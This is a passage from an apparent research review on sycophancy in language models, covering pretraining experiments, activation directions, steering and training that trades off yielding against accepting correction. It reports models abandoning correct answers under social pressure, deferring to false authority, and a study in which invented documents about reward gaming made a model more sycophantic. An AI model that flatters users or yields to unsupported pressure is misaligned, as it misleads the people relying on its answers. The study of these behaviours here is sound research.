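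In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using about 20,000 hours of processor time for each and changing only what the text said about AI. Each version then chose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary version chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. After identical fine-tuning, and with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on the invented documents still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The scenarios included sycophancy, but Tice and colleagues pooled it with deception, power seeking and other topics, so their result doesn't show how much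 sycophancy changed.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports a preliminary experiment at Anthropic that continued the pretraining of a small Claude model on invented documents. One set described Claude as a system that games its reward, scoring well while defeating the purpose of the task, and another described it as one that never does. With only light further training, the first set made the model match users' political views more often, and the second made it do so less often. After supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's usual data, neither set had a significant effect. After reinforcement learning, some effects remained but were weaker.

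These experiments show that pretraining text can influence how an assistant behaves, and that later training can weaken that influence. However, they varied the text's descriptions of AI systems, not its descriptions of how people treat one another. Huang and Cai also cite an anonymous study that included interventions, but it examined deference to suggested answers, which OLMo 2 began to show within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. There seems to be no published experiment that alters human social behaviour in pretraining text and then tests a model for reciprocity, deference to authority or susceptibility to flattery.

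Such an experiment would have to keep the social cues in the text and change only how people respond to them. If researchers deleted every scene with a favour, the model would hardly learn what favours are, so its failure to return one would mean little. In one version of the text, people would agree to requests more often after a favour, as they do now. In another, they would agree equally often whether or not they had received one, and the overall rate of agreement would stay the same. Researchers would make the same edit for flattery. For authority, people in the second version would stop obeying irrelevant titles, but experts would remain as reliable about their own subjects as before, so that the model could still learn when a title is evidence.

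The researchers would train four models, one for each combination of human scenes with or without these edits and training data with or without assistant conversations. They would then fine-tune each model in the same way, testing it before and after with matched requests like those in Regan's experiment.

The editing is the hardest part. A word list can find discussions of AI, but favours and deference appear throughout fiction, letters and transcripts, often without being named, so only a language model could edit enough text. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that the editing model might pass on its own habits through text that looks neutral. The same model would therefore also need to rewrite the unedited version, without changing its outcomes.

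A pilot on favours may not need a full training run. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by changing only the final 10% of training before fine-tuning, and a pilot that did the same would take much less compute. It would still have to test the models both before and after fine-tuning. In the same study, adding documents about badly behaved AI systems made the pretrained model choose more bad actions, but after fine-tuning it chose fewer than the ordinary version.

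## How models represent social cues

Experiments on training data can show when a model starts to give way to social cues, but not what has changed inside it. Researchers who have the model's weights can study this more directly by recording its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model reads. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. If one component handled titles, praise and objections alike, a developer might be able to switch it off. Removing compliance would be harder if each cue had its own component, and harder still if the model also needed those components to accept correction.

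### Finding a direction and testing it

Most of this research looks for directions in a model's activations, like the one Yang and colleagues used to score training data. To find one, researchers usually take the average activation at some layer when the model yields to a cue and subtract the average when it doesn't.

Suppose a layer had two numbers instead of thousands, and they averaged (4, 1) when the model yielded and (1, 1) when it resisted. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (3, 0), so yielding goes with a higher first number and the second number doesn't matter.

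To test whether the direction predicts yielding, researchers score new cases by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. With a direction of (3, 0), an activation of (3, 5) scores 3 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 9. Researchers usually summarize these scores with AUROC, the probability that a random case of yielding scores higher than a random case of resisting. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

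Researchers then use steering to test whether the direction affects behaviour. If it does, adding a multiple of it to the activation should make the model yield more often, and subtracting one should make it yield less often. They can also remove the direction by subtracting however much of it the activation contains, which turns (3, 5) into (0, 5) in the example.

A direction in a model's activations can predict yielding well but fail to steer it. Models yield more on harder questions, so a direction that tracked only difficulty would predict yielding, but subtracting it might not make the model yield less. Steering can also fail because later layers never use the information the direction carries.

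### Attention heads

Genadi and colleagues challenged correct answers from two small models with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether the model had backed down. At layer 15 of Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) was right 99.6% of the time, but steering along directions learned by residual-stream probes barely changed how often Gemma gave up a correct answer. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from wording, since their example of backing down opens with an apology and their example of standing firm doesn't.

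| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B gives up | Llama 3.2 3B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Random directions moved Llama's rate by as much as nine points, so only the attention heads had a clearly larger effect, and in Gemma even their effect was modest. Unlike attention heads, feed-forward blocks process each token separately. The heads that best predicted backing down were a small group in the middle layers. They attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's own apology, while other heads spread their attention more evenly. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024)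 had already found similar heads by a more causal method, tracing which heads most affected the output and then switching them off to check.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction for truthfulness from earlier research. Its answers became more accurate before and after the challenge, but it gave up correct answers about as often as it did without steering. Having the right answer and keeping it under pressure therefore seem to depend on partly different things inside the model. A model can also be polite without yielding. In one example, a steered model apologised for its correct answer about when *Tyrannosaurus* lived, then repeated it.

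A direction that steers a model's behaviour well may not be one the behaviour depends on. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed a Gemma 2 model to be agreeable out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, a probe could tell the three apart perfectly. This is less surprising because the instructions differed, but accuracy was still 96.7% without them, in situations designed to provoke each kind of agreement. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. But removing them from runs that had the instruction disturbed the output less than 7% as much as blanking the whole layer did. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model stores the same information in several places, so deleting one copy may have little effect.

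### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for a sycophancy direction in 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either sycophantic or the opposite, and let each checkpoint continue the text. Another model picked out the coherent continuations that fitted the description. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations. When steering, the researchers scaled each push to the typical size of the model's activations so that they could compare checkpoints.

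The direction had formed by 0.22% of the way through pretraining. It may have formed sooner, but the method couldn't test earlier checkpoints because they couldn't write the passages it needs. Some checkpoints rarely produced convincing examples of a trait, yet their directions steered as strongly as later ones. Steering with the early directions also made the finished assistant more sycophantic, despite its later training. The results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

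The directions changed during pretraining. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The earliest directions for the four traits in the study had a cosine of about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. This is a real but loose resemblance, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero.

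This is good evidence that base models learn to represent sycophancy from ordinary text. OLMo 3 had the sycophancy direction long before its developers added instruction data in mid-training, although web pages containing chatbot conversations could have contributed. But how well a direction steers is weak evidence of how the model behaves by default. The sycophancy direction had less effect after preference training, even though Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3's capitulation rose sharply at that stage.

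### Weak signals in base models

Gupta and colleagues, in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, give much more weight to later training. They tested base and fine-tuned models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue: a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant argument, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, two kinds of example with a misleading pattern, and a wrong answer that the model had supposedly given already. Only the user's suggestion is clearly a social cue.

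A flip meant that the model answered correctly without the cue and chose the cue's answer with it. The Llama 3.1 8B base model flipped 11 times, and its fine-tuned version about 5,950 times. Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, with at most 280 flips in the base model and more than 5,000 after fine-tuning. Only Qwen2.5 flipped more often as a base model than after fine-tuning (5,580 against 3,680). This may be because its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

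Counts can exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers that can flip. But the rates for OLMo 2 also differ widely. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it had right, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Differences in prompts and cues may partly explain why De Marez and colleagues found the opposite.

Most base models hardly ever flipped, so Gupta and colleagues couldn't compute a direction from those models' behaviour. Instead, they gave each base model the questions on which its fine-tuned version had flipped or resisted, and checked whether the base model's activations distinguished the two groups. They then repeated the test without the cue to control for question difficulty. In the four families whose base models rarely flipped, the cue improved AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the fine-tuned models, directions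 beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31, which Gupta and colleagues describe as a signal three to five times stronger.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because the base models' figure excludes the effect of difficulty and the fine-tuned models' figure includes it. The base models also had to predict another model's flips. In addition, the effect of the user's suggestion, the one clear social cue, was well above the average. It raised the base models' AUROC by 0.17, while the five other cues in that comparison raised it by 0.03 on average. Base models apparently detect the user's suggestion, even when they seldom adopt it.

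### Representing a trait before acting on it

The two studies can both be right if a model can represent a trait without acting on it. To predict the next line of a novel about a flatterer, a model needs some representation of flattery, but having that representation doesn't make the model flatter whoever typed the prompt. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the lines of one character, the assistant, and could connect a user's suggestion or objection to a representation built during pretraining.

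The two studies also measured different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' direction separates a character who agrees with people from one who doesn't, while Gupta and colleagues' directions separate questions on which a cue changed the answer from questions on which it didn't. No one seems to have checked, within a single model, whether fine-tuning uses the early sycophancy direction or builds a new one. There is some reason to expect substantial rebuilding, because in the four families whose base models rarely changed their answers in response to a cue, the base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 with the fine-tuned model's. In OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues found that the directions after supervised fine-tuning already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones.

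This account fits sycophancy as a character trait better than it fits deference. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, base models already moved towards an answer when someone suggested it, so pretraining had produced some of the deferential behaviour as well as the representation.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreeing with a user's mistake, agreeing with a user's true claim and praising the user share a direction in a model's activations. Their prompts made simple claims, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, about questions the model could answer correctly without a claim in the prompt. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular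 to both across the layers.

Steering also affected the three behaviours separately. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3 30B, steering towards agreement with mistakes changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, while the larger of the side effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering for praise was less precise in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9 points.

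Developers would want to separate agreement that the facts support from agreement that they don't, but the direction that seems to do this may partly represent truth and falsehood, because the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how the direction relates to honesty. On these easy questions, the unsteered model almost never agreed with mistakes, so the main experiment shows that steering can add this behaviour without disturbing justified agreement. It doesn't show that steering can remove the behaviour as selectively from a model that already has it.

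Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why these results are consistent with earlier work by other researchers that steered "sycophancy" as a whole. A direction derived from mixed examples of agreement and praise contains some of each, so adding it can increase both.

The cues that Gupta and colleagues tested didn't share one direction either. A user's suggested answer and the model's own supposed earlier answer both give the model an answer to copy, yet the cosine between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. Four cues had closely related directions in Qwen2.5 but nearly unrelated ones in Llama. Even so, subtracting one cue's direction corrected some of the flips caused by another. In Llama, subtracting a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of the flips that cue had caused, compared with 21.9% for another cue's direction and 0.8% for a random direction.

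### Users and sources

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra tested whether models handle a user's own claim in the same way as a claim from a source the user cites. One prompt attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. In the other, the user, claiming to be an expert, asserted the same wrong answer. Kumar and Chopra computed a direction for each prompt by subtracting the average activation without any claim. They then removed one direction at a time and measured the percentage-point change in how often the model gave the wrong answer.

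| Model | Direction removed | When a source was wrong | When the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most deference to sources in place, so training a model not to defer to users might not protect it from a false "verified" note in a search result. It is less clear whether removing the source direction leaves deference to users in place, because in OLMo 3.1 it reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

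The separation is surprising because the source and user directions had cosines of 0.90 to 0.99. When two directions have a cosine of 0.95, removing one from a vector that lies along the other leaves a remainder only 31% as long as the original. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the presence of an endorsement, and that the small remainder represents where it came from. They present this as an interpretation, but another result supports it. Adding a direction from the source prompts raised the rate of giving in to a persistent user from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. The changes in three other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

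The two prompts also differed in wording. To control for this, Kumar and Chopra wrote prompts that named the speaker, either the user or a verified expert source, and then quoted the same claim. Without changing the text, they shifted the activations from the source pattern towards the user pattern, which removed 55% to 61% of the difference in compliance. "Verified expert" still describes reliability, so the models may be representing the speaker's trustworthiness as well as their identity. This would fit Tang and Lin's finding that models respond to remarks about a source's track record.

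### Where authority changes an answer

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, traced a wrong hint through the layers of three models. Each prompt contained a medical exam question followed by a hint from someone with a stated level of training. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, a physician's wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 of 32. In Gemma 2 9B, this happened at layer 28 of 42, and hints from less qualified people were too weak to cause it.

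Joswin and colleagues argue that the hint erases the correct answer. They trained probes to predict the correct answer from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to activations on prompts with one. On the questions where Gemma switched to the hinted answer, probe accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy that low shows that the probes were detecting the hinted answer. But the model could still represent the correct answer in a form these probes were not trained to detect, or at an earlier token, so the result doesn't show that the hint erased it.

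One of the paper's examples suggests that the model still has the knowledge. When Gemma reasoned in writing about a patient with diabetes, it correctly worked out what the urine test would show, with or without the hint. With the hint, it then picked an option that contradicted its reasoning. "Override" therefore describes the evidence better than "erasure", and it is more encouraging because training wouldn't have to restore lost knowledge.

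They also found that authority has no general direction. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint and added it to a run with no hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but the average difference over all questions did no better than a random direction. A simpler explanation for the average's failure is that the activations at the layer they used already reflect which letter the hint named. Each question's difference therefore points to a particular answer, and averaging over hints for A, B, C and D cancels these differences out.

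Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about expertise. In each of seven models, the rate of agreement differed by at most 4.4 percentage points between users who called themselves beginners, intermediates or experts. The activations for the three levels largely overlapped, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models don't represent a user's expertise as a meaningful factor. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B and roughly agree on where a user's opinion overrides the model's own answer, which Wang and colleagues put at about layer 19.

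The order of the prompt may explain part of the conflict over expertise. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models it tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. Joswin and colleagues' hints also came from a third person with a specific medical qualification, to whom models may give more weight than to a user's description of themselves. Wang and colleagues also compared how often answers changed, so they could have missed differences in influence too small to change an answer. Yao and colleagues, who measured probabilities, found that even base models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

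### Generosity without reciprocity

There seems to be no published study of how a favour changes a language model's internal state. The closest work concerns generosity. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed an altruism direction for Qwen2.5 7B from its responses to moral dilemmas. They tested the model in the dictator game, where one player decides how to split $100 with another who has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering, and as much as $55 when steered along the altruism direction. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) also steers a model in this game, using a direction based on the difference between generous and selfish prompts.

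In a dictator game, the other player has done nothing that calls for repayment, and Sun and Zhang defined altruism as helping "without expecting something in return". A generous model would give as much to someone who had never helped it as to someone who had. Reciprocity needs a direction for the effect of having received something from a particular person, and that direction could be unrelated to generosity.

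The same researchers also computed a direction for forgiveness and tested it in a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust. As they steered more strongly, a judge model rated the replies as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices became less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence in small steps while sending less money. A direction for gratitude might likewise make a model express more thanks without making it more willing to grant requests, so researchers looking for one would have to measure what the model agrees to do.

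### How much steering corrects

Gupta and colleagues measured how well steering would work as a remedy. For each fine-tuned model, they chose the steering strength that corrected the most flips while keeping at least 90% of the answers that the cue had not changed. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of correct answers a cue would have to flip before steering did more good than harm.

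| Model | Flips corrected | Correct answers kept | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 33% |

If a cue flips a share f of the answers, steering gains (flips corrected) × f and loses (1 − answers kept) × (1 − f). The break-even share is the value of f that makes the two equal. For Mistral, steering gains more than it loses only if the cue has flipped more than two answers in five. Random directions of the same strength corrected fewer than 5% of flips in every model, so the effect is real, but the steering directions still left at least four flips in five uncorrected. Steering also changed 2% to 6% of correct answers on the same questions without the cue, which matters to a developer who would have to leave it on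 all the time. All of these answers were single letters. In a pilot where the models could reason first, the directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to these.

Kumar and Chopra got larger effects by removing a direction for authority when models answered trivia prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer. Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong answer fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. In GPT-OSS and two OLMo models, agreement fell by 16 to 30 percentage points, but remained between 44% and 64%. In Gemma 4, it only fell from 58.7% to 55.8%, although the direction reliably indicated whether an endorsement was present. These figures may be optimistic because Kumar and Chopra chose the layer and strength that worked best. They detected no loss of accuracy on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the tests were small enough to miss a drop of 6 points or more.

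They did not check whether the models could still learn from a source that was right.

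## Reducing compliance without losing warranted correction

In most attempts to reduce sycophancy, researchers did not test whether the model still accepted valid corrections. They measured how often it gave way to users who were wrong, then looked for side effects with ordinary exam questions, in which nobody tries to correct the model. These tests can't distinguish a model that has learned to weigh what users say from one that has learned to disregard it.

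### Training a model to ignore opinions

Wei and colleagues published one of the first remedies in 2023, alongside their measurements of PaLM. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims that were clearly true or false, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They paired each claim with an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models, versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions, to give the right answer whatever the user thought.

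The method needs claims that the model can already judge correctly. Otherwise, the model can't detect a pattern in the right answers and may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and discarded the claims it got wrong. When they skipped this step, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

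The trained models matched users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions without a right answer. The effect was larger on plainly false statements. Before training, most of the models rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 but tended to accept them if the user did. After training, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time, even when the user accepted them, while the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, accepted every one.

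In the template for these examples, the user is a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, and the prompt presents the claim as one about linguistics, so the models learned to give no weight to a specialist's opinion on her own subject. This does no harm when a model can answer correctly without the specialist, but none of the new examples included a user with information the model lacked. An assistant trained on such examples would learn to disregard the letting agent's title, but would see no examples of evidence like a signed amendment.

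*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a later version of the idea. It pairs each question with a copy in which the user says they like a wrong option, and trains the model to answer the copy as it answers the original. The target answers come from the model itself, because training on answers from an older, weaker model can make it less capable. The paper checks for side effects by measuring accuracy on unmodified exam questions, so this test also would not detect that a model had stopped accepting corrections.

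### Yielding and updating measured separately

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both behaviours in the same models. Each model first answered a question. If it was right, a user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. This gives two rates:

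unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure / all first answers that were right

warranted updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all first answers that were wrong

A good model rarely abandons a right answer when a user objects without evidence, and often corrects a wrong one when given good information. Ma and colleagues tested four open models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned more than 70% of their right answers on average, Gemma 3 4B abandoned 50%, and Qwen3 8B only 17%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes when they saw a note with good information, but 7 to 15 percentage points fewer when the user presented the same content as a personal opinion. The models were therefore too ready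 to follow users who gave no evidence, and less ready to use good information when it came from a user.

The researchers then trained each model on ranked pairs of its own responses. One set of pairs favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, another favoured accepting evidence, and a third combined the two. The table gives the changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 on two of the datasets.

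| Dataset | Trained on | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA | pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | evidence only | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

The first row is the bad case, where training made the model change its answers less often but did not make it reliable. On a separate set of EX-FEVER claims, the untrained Llama yielded 91% of the time and corrected 80% of its mistakes when it was shown the note. If it started from similar rates here, then after training it still gave up more than half of its right answers but corrected only about a quarter of its wrong ones.

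Adding examples of justified correction to the training nearly eliminated that side effect. On EX-FEVER, joint training kept four fifths of the reduction in yielding without reducing updating. On PopQA, it improved all three measures, and accuracy on the first answer rose by 5.6 points as well. Training on pressure alone also improved updating on PopQA, so it doesn't always make a model resist justified correction.

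The results were less consistent across all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. Pressure-only training reduced yielding in 12 combinations, but at least one of the updating rates fell in nine of those. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3, which seldom yielded before training and yielded more afterward. Joint training improved one measure but worsened another in seven of the 16 combinations.

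That count gives small and large losses equal weight. Gemma's joint training on EX-FEVER is among the seven because updating from the note fell by 0.5 points, even though yielding fell by 15.4 points and updating from the user rose by 4.9. But some losses were serious, such as the 24.3-point fall in Llama 3.2's updating from notes on EX-FEVER, even after joint training.

The notes in these tests always supported the right answer. A model could therefore do well by learning to change its answer when given a passage of reference prose and keep it when given an opinion. In the lease example, such a model would accept an amendment about a different flat. Ma and colleagues leave false, irrelevant and conflicting evidence for later work, so their updating rate can't show whether a model is judging evidence or recognising its format.

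### Deference as a kind of updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer an explanation of why reducing one behaviour can reduce the other. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they argue that models use a user's opinion as they use any other information in the prompt, but give it too much weight. On this view, deference to users is a fault in a generally useful process and has little to do with a desire for approval.

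Researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a sentence that endorsed a wrong option. Experts, textbooks and lookup tools influenced the models more than the user did, and the user influenced them more than an unnamed third party did. The models also followed a source more often as its accuracy, stated in the prompt, rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

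The next experiment tested whether models agree to please someone. In one condition, the researchers told the model that the user would see its answer and might reply. In the other, they said that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts stated that only factual correctness counted towards the score. The user's wrong opinion shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. To check that the models had taken in the instructions, the researchers added a points game in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response.

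This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. It is weaker evidence against a social origin, because training that rewarded agreement could have left a habit that persists without an audience. Similarly, in Whatley and colleagues' experiment with people, receiving a favour appeared to raise compliance even when the person who had done the favour would never find out whether the recipient complied.

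Another of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's results fits their explanation less well. They tested two small open models on prompts in which the user wished for a wrong answer, using phrases such as "I'd be pleased if you said". A wish is no evidence that an answer is right, yet Qwen2.5 7B gave way to wishes on 73.6% of questions, compared with 51.3% when users said they believed the answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave way to both about equally often (57.7% and 57.4%). Both kinds of sentence name the wrong option, so the mention alone may explain some of the effect. But if models shifted only as far as a statement seemed to support an answer, wishes should have had less effect than beliefs.

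Wishes were also much easier to counter. A system prompt told the models not to be overly agreeable and to consider whether the user was right. It reduced yielding to wishes from 57.7% to 4.3% in Llama and from 73.6% to 41.8% in Qwen2.5. When the user claimed to have a reason, yielding fell only from 89.7% to 79.2% in Llama and from 72.1% to 70.1% in Qwen2.5. These reasons were empty (for instance, that the wording ruled out the other choices), so the models should have resisted them too. The instruction evidently helped against an open social cue but did little when the cue looked like an argument. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 57.0% to 35.9%, even without user pressure.

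The four commercial models differed widely in how often they deferred. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and it resisted even when the source was right and its own first answer was wrong. Sonnet's near-total acceptance isn't good judgement either, since half of the suggestions in this test were wrong.

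Opus may simply start with larger leads, in which case any claim would change fewer of its answers. The researchers acknowledge this. To rule it out as a general explanation, they compared each model with itself under different system prompts. Prompts that warned only about users also made the models less willing to follow credible sources, and the drop in following users was closely correlated with the drop in following sources (0.87).

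### What shared components imply

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then looked for the same link inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For each weight w, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss on 512 sycophantic responses, which makes those responses less likely:

predicted change in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

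They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest, about one weight in ten million. Llama's yielding fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen2.5's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Performance on most general tests changed little.

The next table shows how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it named, before and after the pruning.

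| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source names a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source names the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of mistaken users by 35% and the effect of reliable corrections by 53%, so it weakened the useful behaviour more than the harmful one. In Qwen2.5, the reductions were 42% and 25%. The pruned models could still learn an arbitrary labelling scheme from examples in the prompt, which suggests that pruning made them less responsive to claims about answers without removing their general ability to use context.

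Ma and colleagues also found that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence share components. They ranked neurons and attention heads by how much each contributed to a change of answer under pressure, then ranked them again for changes in response to evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of the top 50 heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model. The directions for yielding and updating had average cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84.

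The cosines are weak evidence. Ma and colleagues calculated both directions by subtracting the model's activation before it received any reply, so each direction includes the effect of receiving any second message. If that common part were about 1.2 times as long as the part specific to each behaviour, the cosine would be 0.6 even if the specific parts were perpendicular. A neutral reply would have been a better baseline. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between similar directions, but withdrew the result after getting values between 0.6 and 0.9 with shuffled labels.

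The overlap in neurons has a related weakness, since a neuron that strongly influences the answer may rank highly regardless of what the message says. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's comparison of weights is more convincing because it controls for this. They selected a second set of 1,000 weights from responses to reliable sources, and 30% of these in Qwen2.5 and 39% in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1% or less, while two sycophancy sets selected using different examples overlapped by 70% and 85%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but more weights seem to matter for only one of them.

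Even complete overlap in some components would not make the behaviours inseparable. Suppose a claim in the prompt changes the log-odds of an answer by

push = g × (a × opinion + b × evidence),

where opinion and evidence are each 1 if present and 0 if not. Let g be 2, a be 2 and b be 3. A bare opinion then has a push of 4, and evidence has a push of 6. Halving g reduces these to 2 and 3, so the model resists pressure better and accepts fewer corrections. Reducing a to 0.5 lowers the push of an opinion to 1 and leaves that of evidence at 6. A search for components that support both behaviours will find g, but training can still change a.

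Real networks are far more complicated, but Ma and colleagues' results on EX-FEVER are consistent with this account. Pressure-only training reduced both behaviours in Llama 3.1, as a smaller g would, while joint training reduced only the unwanted one. In the pruning experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise left updating out of the behaviours to preserve, because they wanted to see whether the effect would spread. Repeating the experiment with reliable corrections among the protected examples would show how much of the loss of updating could be avoided.

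Steering is a more direct way to attempt the separation. Ma and colleagues removed from each of the two directions its component along the other, then steered with what remained. They called a setting selective if both updating rates rose and yielding did not. Removing the overlap raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36. The gains were modest, and the test was small, with 120 questions. At its best selective setting, Llama 3.1 abandoned five fewer of its 53 right answers and corrected three more wrong answers in response to the note and one more in response to the user. In Lee's experiments with Qwen3 4B, steering at full strength stopped the model from abandoning right answers but reduced corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%.

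### Reasoning before answering

The sharpest conflicts between resisting pressure and accepting correction occur in models that answer almost immediately. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee told models that their answer didn't seem right, without giving a reason, and varied how much they could write before answering again. Llama's and OpenAI's tokens differ in length, but in ordinary English 96 tokens are a few sentences and 1,024 are about a page and a half.

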